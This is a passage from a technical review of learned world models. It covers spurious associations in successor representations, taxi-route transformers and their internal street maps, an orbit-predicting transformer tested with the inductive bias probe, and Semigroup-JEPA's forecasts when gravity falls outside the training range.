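The experiments also don't establish what people use alongside a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues mention planning at the moment of choice and replay during pauses, but call both accounts speculative without direct evidence. Using a similar three-phase design, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues concluded in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* that replay helps people plan. However, their task changed which second-stage state gave the most reward and kept the links between states the same. A successor representation can sometimes handle that kind of change without replay, so the study doesn't show whether replay helps people adapt to a rerouted link.

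### Causes that occur together

In the chains, M merged mechanisms that followed one another in time, but mechanisms that run side by side can merge too. Prentis and Bakkour (2025), in *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, studied learners that predict the future of each feature of a state separately. Suppose feature A1 produces A2 and feature B1 produces B2. If A1 and B1 appear together, A2 and B2 follow together, and the learner strengthens two causal associations (A1 to A2 and B1 to B2) and two spurious ones (A1 to B2 and B1 to A2).

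Prentis and Bakkour simulated such learners on causal chains of one to four steps. With one feature per state, the learners did equally well at every length by the end of training. With two features, they settled at lower rewards, especially on longer chains. A version of the learner that ignored the spurious associations did about as well as in the one-feature case, so the associations caused the lower rewards.

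A rough count shows why spurious predictions build up. If the learner adds together the stored predictions of both features that come next, and partners vary between episodes, the one-step prediction for A1 contains A2 and B2, so half of it is spurious. The two-step prediction contains the causal features A2 and A3 and the spurious features B2 and B3. It also inherits a spurious third-step prediction from each of A2 and B2, so roughly four of its six parts are spurious. The learner has copied earlier errors into a longer forecast, much as temporal-difference learning copies an outdated row.

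To see whether people limit this problem, Prentis and Bakkour had 100 online participants combine two parts, such as a head and an antenna, into a "builder" robot that would produce a target robot. Each builder part always produced one particular output part. For half the participants, the output part was from the same category as the builder part, so that heads produced heads, and for the other half it was from a different category. Participants completed 72 training trials and then 144 test trials without feedback, many of them with new combinations of parts.

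During training, the choices of the group with matching categories depended more on causal associations relative to spurious ones (estimated difference 0.875, 95% interval 0.17 to 1.56). One sentence of the preprint gives the opposite direction, but its interpretation and later discussion do not. Rewards in this group also differed less between frequent and rare targets, as expected if participants had learned the separate mechanisms instead of whole robots.

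New combinations are the more important test of robustness. They change which causes occur together but not the effect of each cause, so they amount to a driver shift. Prentis and Bakkour found no reliable advantage for matching categories on new sets of parts (estimate 0.025, interval −0.019 to 0.069). They suggest that the task was too simple, and support this with simulations based on the 46 participants whose choices the feature-based model described best. After 1,080 training trials with two-part robots, simulated learners with little bias against spurious associations did at least as well as the others on familiar combinations but notably worse on new ones, a weakness that testing only on the training combinations would not have revealed.

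*eLife* published the preprint together with three reviews, and the reviewers doubted that the human data support such a broad account. The robot task has only one step, so it can't test the long-range predictions that distinguish a successor representation from simpler kinds of learning. The advantage on new combinations was missing, and the fitted bias parameter did not differ between the two groups either. One reviewer worried that the sample was too small to detect some effects. Another pointed out that about a quarter of participants seemed not to have learned the task, and that others appeared to learn about whole combinations. Random choice best described 24% of participants, and the feature-based model best described 46%.

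Reviewers also questioned whether people really expect a robot's head to determine the head of the robot it builds. Participants may have learned this pattern during the experiment rather than expecting it beforehand. A further objection is that, in the simulations, enough training should make the causal association the stronger one if A1 appears with many different partners, because A2 follows A1 every time and B2 only sometimes. Letting weak associations decay would widen the difference. The harm from spurious associations therefore depends on how often the same causes appear together. If A1 and B1 always appear together, more training won't separate their effects, but showing A1 with a new partner can.

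In their provisional reply, Prentis and Bakkour promised an experiment with several causal steps, a direct measure of which parts participants consider related, and comparisons with other models, including model-based planning. The multi-step experiment would be the first to test in people whether spurious associations do more harm as the causal chain gets longer, which was their main simulation result.

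## Transformers trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

The successor representation is a table, so anyone can look up which entries went wrong. The latent of a large neural network is harder to check because it consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers whose meaning researchers must establish by experiment. The networks in this section are mostly transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as the turns of a taxi ride or the positions of a planet, and learns to predict the next one. A mechanism called attention lets it use any earlier token in its prediction.

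### Taxi rides with forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a transformer that predicts taxi turns also learns the street map. They took pickup and dropoff points from real rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination and the turns, which were written as compass directions. One dataset contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths computed after random changes to the street lengths, and the largest contained 91 million random walks. The models had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

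The transformers trained on taxi routes did very well on the usual measures. Their top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

At each step of the detour test, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with another legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid. In the last column, the replacement was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest.

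| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 75%, lowest-ranked turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 | 51 |

A rough calculation suggests that the first model failed on nearly every route that had a detour. The shortest-path sequences average about 41 tokens, or 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such routes would have at least one, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points.

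A detour in this test puts the taxi somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, but the street map stays the same. The change therefore resembles a driver shift more than the rerouted links of the previous section. A model that had a correct map and could use it from any location would have no trouble.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had no such map. Two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, but even for the random-walk model they did so only about half the time. The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of that model's routes, using an algorithm that added false streets only when a route required them. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed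 map was much closer to the real one.

### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later revised part of this early result in *World Modeling in Transformers*. For every intersection, they averaged the random-walk model's internal activity over rides that passed through it, then subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction that represents that intersection. Matching the activity on new rides to the nearest average identified the taxi's position with 99.7% accuracy.

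The model might not use the taxi position that can be read from its activity, so the researchers edited that position. In 200 scenes, they removed the direction in the model's activity that represents the taxi's true intersection and added the direction for another intersection, one move from the destination. The model then output the correct turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The model also encodes how streets connect. Linear probes on its activity predicted which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections that were not in the probes' training data.

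The model has a good map but still makes illegal moves because its internal directions for different intersections overlap. The 4,516 directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, a different intersection can become the most active, and the model may pick a turn that is legal there but not at the true intersection. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data. In the routes used to draw the map, they make up 5.4% of states but account for 57% of illegal moves.

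Repeated detours push the taxi into the same region, late in its ride and far from its destination, because the lowest-ranked legal turn nearly always leads away from the destination. But Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed the latent no more than an ordinary one did.

If misplacement causes the failures, correcting the position should prevent them. Adding the correct intersection's direction after each move raised the share of ordinary routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two thirds of the failures. With detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, removing about a quarter of the failures. Either the correction is too weak with detours or something besides misplacement is wrong.

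Beckmann and colleagues compared five models in the same way. Their detour test forces turns with a probability of 75%, and each forced turn is the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

| Training routes and objective | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections decoded | Success under detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
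| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence and the detour results both support the original verdict. The training data seem to matter most. A shortest path takes only turns that help reach its destination, while a random walk can take any legal turn. The large random-walk model has a good map of the streets but still fails more than a third of the detour rides. A smaller random-walk model has a slightly worse map but does better because it loses track of its location about a third as often.

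The last row uses a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). The network is trained both to predict the next token and to make its next latent predictable from the current latent and the next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model achieves both goals perfectly, its latent contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, which is Quellec's predictive sufficiency. The extra objective improved the encoding of streets by 13 points, but success under detours by only one.

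### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a more general law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the underlying law. They simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token.

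On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last position, their squared error was about 6,000 times lower one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

In Newtonian mechanics the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the model had learned to think in these terms, so to speak, Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe. It rests on the fact that a small dataset is compatible with many rules, so whatever a model infers from one reveals which rules it favours. The probe works as follows:

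1. Choose the state that a good model of the environment should track.
2. Make up many small tasks whose correct answers depend only on that state. For orbits there were 100 tasks, each with 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained model on each task.
4. Let every copy answer for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs in similar states receive similar answers across the copies, and inputs in different states different ones. An "oracle", which works from the true state, supplies the standard.

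The orbit model did poorly. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. A simpler model trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses had almost the same result.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which follows directly from the state. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, the remaining predictions were poor. For a larger test they fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted force magnitudes. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned, among others:

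- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Each sample gave a different formula, and three of the five don't contain the distance r. The search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a control, a simple method that looked up the two most similar true states in the training data.

Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned predictions. If those predictions follow no short formula, a search restricted to short formulas will return whichever one happens to fit the sampled points. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning did not lead to Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the model contains several laws of its own.

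The experiment also does not directly test changed dynamics, because gravity is the same in pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, and only the task is new. Researchers have tested other models to see whether they keep predicting well when gravity itself changes.

### States that allow the same next token

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their models group states by which tokens may come next. Their simplest example is a track with five positions. At each step an agent chooses at random among the legal moves. It can stay, move left unless it is at position 1, or move right unless it is at position 5.

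| Position | Legal moves | Probability of each | Lowest expected loss on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 1/2 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| 2, 3, 4 | left, stay, right | 1/3 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| 5 | left, stay | 1/2 | log 2 = 0.69 |

A latent with three values (left end, middle, right end) is enough to reach the lowest loss on the next token, even though it groups positions 2, 3 and 4 together. The differences between these positions matter one step later, because a move to the left reaches the end from position 2 but not from position 3.

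A recurrent network reads each token once and carries a summary forward, so it must keep the exact position in that summary. A transformer can instead recompute the position from the earlier moves. Teoh and colleagues make the more general point that, because attention can look up the past, ordinary next-token training doesn't reward a transformer for packing everything relevant into one latent. Its predictions can be optimal at every step even if the latent at any single step doesn't contain enough information to predict what follows.

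The probe results fit this account. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the models did worse as the track got longer.

The same grouping appears in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games proposed legal moves 99.9% of the time, but when fine-tuned on small made-up tasks, it often gave the same answer for different boards. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. All five network designs scored higher when the legal moves differed, for both Othello and the track. In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board. When a predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly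 the same legal moves as the true board.

Merging positions in the latent doesn't hurt predictions while the rules stay fixed, but it can make the model harder to repair when they change. Suppose a wall goes up between positions 3 and 4. A model whose latent separates the positions has to change its predictions at two of them. If a model's latent has only one value for the middle of the track, no new predictor on top of that latent can help, and the encoder has to learn a distinction that wasn't necessary before.

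The prediction target affects which states a transformer represents similarly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained transformers to predict several tokens ahead. On street-like graphs, they compared latents that lead to different tokens at the next step but the same token two steps later. With ordinary training, these pairs were no more similar than random pairs, but with a two-token target, their cosine similarity was 0.21 higher than that of random pairs.

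Training a model to predict several tokens at once helps it recognise that different histories lead to the same place, but it can also make the model learn connections that don't exist. In a small linear example, the data contained only the paths A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, a model trained to predict two tokens at once also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. To counter this, Zhong and colleagues tie the longer-range predictions to the latent states the network reaches, and they report more robust routes on the Manhattan data.

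The random-walk taxi model only partly merges intersections that allow the same turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91% of the intersection directions lay closest to the average of their own group. Individual intersections could still be identified almost without error. In the one training run they followed, the model first grouped intersections by legal turns and only later distinguished them. The remaining overlap is useful when the model briefly mistakes one intersection for another, because the two often allow the same turns. The next move then stays legal, and the model can recover its position from the preceding moves.

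### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) responds to the orbit study by explaining why the transformer failed and proposing remedies. (Its first author, Ziming Liu, is not the Kejun Liu who proposed the predictive-causal gap.) The paper traces the first problem to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts out with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

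In the published model this had only partly worked. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the bin vectors had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit, seen through that readout, became four blurred clouds. In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall in R² followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

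They think a model with a poor spatial map cannot learn gravity, since the force depends on distance. That may be too strong, because the readout covers only the vectors that enter the network, and only in linear form. The model predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have distinguished nearby bins somehow.

Liu and colleagues dropped the bins and fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well, which Liu and colleagues explained by the way errors build up. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, each small mistake enters the next prediction, and the simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network better at handling imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen noise level, continuous coordinates gave lower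 errors than bins at every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

This still did not produce a force-based model. Whether the network learned one depended on how many past positions it was given. Over a short time step, Newton's law determines the next position from the last two, so Liu and colleagues compared contexts of 2 and 100 positions. They then looked for linear readouts of the force and the ellipse's parameters.

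| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it when the context is long, but it computes something close to the gravitational force when the context is short. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

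Much the same quantities can be computed from either network's input. In these data the sun's pull is the same in every orbit, so the current position determines the force, and two positions in quick succession also determine the ellipse. The networks differ in which quantity a linear readout can recover from the latent. The long-context network, which fits ellipses, forecast more accurately on the training distribution. The researchers obtained the force-based model by withholding information that would have lowered the error.

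The reply doesn't settle the original question, because its orbits are simpler. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas the earlier study varied it from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. A context of 2 works only because the mass is fixed. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving, but calculating how strongly the star pulls on it takes at least three. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear readouts and did not run the inductive bias probe, which the original model failed, so nobody knows whether their force-based network would pass it.

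### A planet pushed off its orbit

Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on mechanisms would do better far outside its training data, but they did not test this. The following is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result. It assumes that the short-context network applies the force law exactly and that the long-context network fits one ellipse to all the positions it sees, weighting them equally.

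A planet on a circular orbit with radius 1 and speed 1, in the study's units, observed every 0.2 time units, would complete a circuit in about 31 steps. If a push just after an observation raised its speed by 10%, with gravity unchanged, its new orbit would be an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.27 and an eccentricity of 0.21, well within the range of the training data.

The force-based network computes roughly

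next position = 2 × current position − previous position − 0.04 × (current position) / r³

where 0.04 is the square of the time step. Its first forecast after the push relies on the old speed and misses by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. For the second forecast, both of the positions it uses lie on the new orbit, so it is correct again. If the push comes halfway between two observations, there are two misses of about 0.01, since one pair of positions straddles the push. The force-based network therefore recovers after one or two steps.

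The ellipse-fitter still uses the positions from before the push as evidence. They make up 90% of its window after 10 steps on the new orbit, and half after 50 steps. The last of them drops out after 100 steps, a little more than two circuits of the new orbit. The trajectories in the study are only 100 positions long, so in that setting the old positions would never drop out.

A real network might recover faster, because attention can give more weight to recent positions. The force could also be partly read from the long-context network. But no planet was ever pushed during training, so nothing in training taught the network when to disregard older positions. On undisturbed orbits, it is better to use all the positions because this averages out noise. If each coordinate carries noise of 0.1, the speed estimated from only two positions is off by about 0.1 × √2 / 0.2 = 0.7 in each direction,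 for a planet whose true speed is 1.

The force-based network is fast here because the push changes the planet's state but not the law of motion. If the sun's pull became stronger instead, the network would keep applying the old strength, which is fixed in its weights, and two positions would not reveal the error.

### What a failed probe can establish

The taxi case is the clearest reason not to conclude from a failed behavioural test that a model contains no map. Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the test in which two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations. Of the 146 pairs of routes they inspected, 94 failed, but in all 146 the model's latent correctly identified the shared intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes,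 the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still placed the taxi correctly at the start of nearly every continuation.

The inductive bias probe evidently missed something useful that the transformer had learned about the Othello board in pretraining. After pretraining on games, the model's score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70, and its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet pretraining helped a great deal when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on real questions about the board. Accuracy in judging which colour had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%.

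Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into a ratio and give the absolute value of its correlation with performance on three transfer tasks. When recalculated from their published scores for all ten models, trained and untrained, the ratio's correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the reported values in size, but the minus signs mean that models with better probe scores did worse. One untrained model with an extreme ratio strongly influences the correlations, but they stay negative without it. The probe may still measure what a model infers from 100 examples, but these data don't support using it to predict how well a model will transfer with more.

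A successful probe can also mislead. The linear probe of 2024 located the taxi in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, even though that model could not handle a single detour. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections in a model trained on the same kind of routes. The figures may differ because the first counts positions along rides, so busy intersections dominate it. Some structure is readable even in an untrained network. A linear readout of latitude from the intersection directions had an R² of 0.53 in a network with random weights, compared with 0.99 in the random-walk model. Editing the latent and observing the next move gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses what the probe finds.

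A map that the model can't use reliably is little better than no map for finding a valid route, but the difference matters a lot for repairing the model. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding training rides that are long and still far from their destination, which would give the random-walk model practice tracking its position on the map it already has. The shortest-path models would first have to learn the map.

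## Learned world models under gravity outside the training range

The orbit experiments used the same strength of gravity in training and testing. Prediction is harder when that strength changes. A falling ball accelerates at 3.7 m/s² on Mars and 9.8 m/s² on Earth, so a forecast fitted to one planet is wrong on the other. A world model can handle this change only if it receives the strength of gravity as an input or infers it from the motion so far.

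Interpolation, extrapolation and adaptation are easy to confuse. A model interpolates when it forecasts accurately at a new gravity value inside the training range. It extrapolates when it forecasts accurately outside that range without further training. It adapts when it forecasts accurately after training on data from the new conditions.

### A model that receives gravity as an input

*Semigroup-JEPA* (Andy Zeyi Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends LeWM, one of the JEPAs from the video experiments, to simulated scenes with varying gravity. Gravity, g, is constant within each clip, and the model receives it at every frame as an extra component of the action. This turns a mechanism shift into a driver shift, because gravity becomes an observed cause and the way it acts on a falling object stays the same, much as adding people's whereabouts to the demand graph did for the French lockdown.

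The original LeWM learns to forecast one frame ahead, always starting from true latents. Semigroup-JEPA reads 20 frames, forecasts the next latent, adds that forecast to its history and repeats until it is five frames ahead. The loss combines all five errors, each weighted 5% less than the one before, and trains both the encoder and the predictor. The name comes from the fact that, at fixed gravity, running the model for three steps and then two is the same as running it for five.

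Liu and colleagues prove with a small example that training on several steps can change which latent is best. In the example, four independent quantities keep 40%, 80%, 15% and 60% of their value at each step. The latent is a single number that combines either the first two quantities or the last two, and the predictor multiplies it by a constant. The best one-step constant is 0.6 for the first pair and 0.375 for the second.

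| Latent combines | Error after one step | Error after two steps, same constant |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that keep 40% and 80% | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Quantities that keep 15% and 60% | 0.051 | 0.031 |

Switching from a one-step to a two-step loss can change which latent scores better, as it does here from the first to the second. This example doesn't show that longer forecasts always produce a better encoder.

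For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues simulated 8,000 four-second training clips per task. In the two-dimensional tasks, a square or triangle gets a push, then falls and bounces inside a box. They drew training gravity from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 95% of clips had values between 3 and 5. They tested at 25 values from −2 to 10, with objects falling upwards at negative values. Only five of the test values lie between 3 and 5, so averages across them mostly reflect extrapolation.

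The baselines were the original LeWM and DINO-WM, which keeps its pretrained image encoder frozen. Because the datasets store gravity as part of the action, the baselines receive it too, so their weaker results don't show what happens when a model lacks this input. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the gravity value given to trained models, and the error was lowest when the value matched the clip, which shows that the predictor uses it.

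### Prediction and catching

The table compares DINO-WM with the version of Semigroup-JEPA that uses a GRU as its predictor, the same kind of recurrent network as in Kejun Liu's experiments. All figures are averages over the tested gravity values. In the flying-ball, paddle and basket tasks, training gravity was centred on 9.8 with a standard deviation of 2, and test gravity ranged from 0 to 20. In the catching task, training gravity was centred on 4, and test gravity ranged from −1 to 10.

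| Test | Semigroup-JEPA | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Square, position error after 44 frames | 1.03 m | 2.01 m |
| Triangle, position error after 44 frames | 2.53 m | 2.76 m |
| Flying ball, mean position error over 44 frames | 0.049 m | 0.071 m |
| Robot arm catches a ball | 23.3% | 9.5% |
| Robot arm keeps a ball bouncing on a paddle | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Robot arm hits a ball into a basket | 30.5% | 27.4% |

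The original LeWM's position error was 2.07 m for the square, 2.63 m for the triangle and 0.099 m for the flying ball. Semigroup-JEPA's advantage was clear for the square but small for the triangle, whose uneven collisions amplify small errors. Semigroup-JEPA located the flying ball most accurately at 22 of the 25 gravity values, but DINO-WM had a lower velocity error by the last frame.

Liu and colleagues measured control by freezing each encoder and training a separate controller on its latents, using recordings of successful episodes. The controller also receives the gravity value. It doesn't use the world model's predictor, so the control scores reflect the information the encoder keeps and how well the controller uses it.

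The arm with Semigroup-JEPA's encoder misses more than three quarters of the balls overall, and even at the centre of the training range it catches only 42.3%, against 16.0% for DINO-WM. The ratio between the two is about 2.6 there and about 2.5 overall. If Semigroup-JEPA's encoder were especially good at extrapolation, the ratio should be larger away from the centre, so the result looks more like a general advantage that persists when gravity changes. Part of this advantage may come from the inputs, since the DINO-WM controller receives an average over all image patches, which could blur the position of a small ball.

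The basket result is less reliable than the catching result, where Semigroup-JEPA was ahead at every gravity value. In the basket task, DINO-WM scored 61.2% and Semigroup-JEPA 1.8% at a gravity of 13.9, but at 16.0 they scored 0.8% and 58.6%. Both gaps recurred in all five repetitions, but those repetitions reused the same trained controllers. If the 25 gravity values count equally, a 58-point gap at one of them changes the average by 2.3 points, and Semigroup-JEPA's average lead is 3.1 points.

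### How far training error can grow

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the one-step error at an unfamiliar gravity. A simplified version with a single error shows how it works. Suppose the predictor's error is a straight-line function of gravity,

e(g) = α + β(g − μ)

where μ is the mean training gravity and σ its standard deviation. The mean squared training error is then ε² = α² + β²σ², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

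e(g)² ≤ ε² × [1 + (g − μ)²/σ²]

The expression in square brackets is the coverage factor, which measures how well the training gravities cover the test gravity. At g = 9 it is 1 + (9 − 4)²/0.5² = 101. This factor applies to the squared error, so the bound on the error itself grows by a factor of √101, or about 10.

| Test gravity | Growth of the bound, training spread 0.5 | Growth of the bound, training spread 2 |
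|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.2 |

The actual error need not grow this much. The error at 9 is the same as in training if all of the training error is a constant offset (β = 0), and exactly ten times the training error if all of it comes from a wrong slope (α = 0). A model can have the slope quite wrong and still look accurate on a narrow band because gravity hardly varies there. Haavelmo described this problem.

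The full bound multiplies the square root of the coverage factor by the sum of two training errors:

one-step error ≤ √(coverage factor) × (B₁ × predictor error + B₂ × encoder omission)

B₁ and B₂ limit the size of the latent and of the full state. Predictor error occurs when the predictor updates the latent incorrectly. Encoder omission occurs when the encoder discards something that affects the next latent. For example, if the encoder drops a ball's velocity, no predictor can predict the next position from the current position and gravity alone. Supplying gravity as an input does not remove either error.

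The bound also requires the true and learned dynamics to depend on gravity in the same way. In free flight this dependence is linear, since speed and height both change in proportion to g. For example, a ball dropped from 2 m is at height 2 − 0.32g after 0.8 seconds, provided it hasn't yet reached the floor. For gravities between 3 and 5 it is still in the air, but at g = 9 the formula puts it 0.88 m below the floor, when it has already bounced. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth function can match the correct predictor at every gravity in a finite training set and still be wrong by any amount at another value. The training loss does not force a neural network to learn the linear dependence.

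### Whether the encoder or the predictor carries the gain

Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about the source of the improvement. In the introduction, they attribute the gain to the GRU predictor because retraining it degrades performance, while retraining the encoder leaves performance unchanged. In the abstract, they attribute most of the gain to the encoder, and their reported experiments support this second claim.

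The researchers froze two encoders, one trained with a GRU and one with a transformer, and then trained new predictors of both kinds on top of each. The table gives the average error over 44 steps in the square task, minus the probe's error on true latents.

| Frozen encoder | New GRU predictor | New transformer predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a GRU | 1.376 | 1.269 |
| Trained with a transformer | 1.555 | 1.453 |

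The encoder trained with a GRU gives errors about 12% lower than the other encoder, whether the new predictor is a GRU or a transformer, though the new transformer predicts better than the new GRU on both encoders. This encoder's advantage is mostly in velocity. After 44 steps with a new GRU, its velocity error was 3.80, compared with 5.34 for the other encoder, but its position error was slightly higher (3.00 against 2.83).

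Another experiment compared the Semigroup-JEPA and DINO-WM encoders, again with a new GRU on each. When every forecast started from 20 true frames, Semigroup-JEPA's one-step error was about 32% lower at gravities of 2 or less and 6 or more. When the predictors continued from their own forecasts, the gap became several times larger, peaked after about 20 steps and then shrank.

These results don't show that training on several steps made the encoder better. Both encoders in the table were trained on five-step forecasts, so swapping them compares training with a GRU to training with a transformer, with one training run of each. The original LeWM differs in the kind of predictor, the number of steps and the weight on SIGReg, so a comparison with it can't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

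The original predictor may also matter more than the swap suggests. After 44 steps, the Semigroup-JEPA encoder had a position error of 1.03 m with its original GRU and 3.00, apparently in the same units, with a new one. The encoders rank in the same order with new predictors, but this encoder is less accurate without its original predictor, perhaps because the two had adjusted to each other during joint training.

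### Adaptation with a few new gravity values

Liu and colleagues also adapted each model by training it further on 800 clips at each of four gravity values (0, 2, 6 and 8), then tested it at 13 other values between 0 and 8. Most of these test values were outside the original training range, but all were within the range covered by the further training. Averaged over two shapes and four models, the error fell by 6.9% when the further training used only the new clips, and by 14.1% when it also included 5,000 clips at the original gravity values.

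Old data helped here, although it slowed the repair of the demand forecast. Each clip includes its value of g, so one function can fit both old and new clips. Training on old clips also helped models retain what they had already learned. Of the eight models trained on the mixture, four kept their errors in the original range within 5% of the earlier level, while none of those trained only on new clips did. Still, the gains are modest for 3,200 new clips, which equal 40% of the original training set.

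### Inferring gravity from recent motion

If nobody supplies g, a model trained on clips with many different gravities can still lower its error by estimating g from the motion. The best forecast is again the average outcome given the history, and splitting that average by gravity gives

best forecast = sum over g of P(g | history) × (forecast if gravity is g)

So the best predictor has to behave as if it inferred gravity, even though the training loss never mentions it.

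A calculation with only two possible gravities shows the inference step by step. Half of the training clips have g = 4 and half have g = 9. At every step of 0.1 seconds, a falling ball gains 0.4 m/s of speed in the first case and 0.9 m/s in the second, plus gusts of wind with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, each observed gain x adds

[(x − 0.4)² − (x − 0.9)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 2x − 1.3

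to the log-odds that gravity is 9.

| Observed gain | Log-odds for g = 9 | Probability of g = 9 | Forecast of the next gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 75% | 0.78 |

If gravity really is 9, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.5 per step and reach about 5 after ten steps, a probability of more than 99%. The network's weights stay fixed. Only the latent changes, and it needs to store just one number for this, the log-odds. The Kalman filter with a fixed persistence couldn't do this kind of re-estimation inside its representation.

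The predictor can infer only gravity values that training made plausible. If gravity is 15, the gains average 1.5, but after five steps the predictor assigns almost all its probability to g = 9. It keeps forecasting gains of 0.9, which is 0.6 too low, and a longer history only increases the probability it assigns to the wrong value.

Training on a continuous range of gravities helps more when the range is wide. Under the same wind, a single speed gain measures g with an error whose standard deviation is 5. If training gravities have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best predictor needs (5/0.5)² = 100 steps to move its estimate halfway from 4 to the average of its measurements. With a standard deviation of 2, it needs about 6. A predictor trained on a narrow range correctly gives little weight to signs of unusual gravity, because in training they were nearly always caused by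 wind, but it is then slow to respond when gravity really is unusual.
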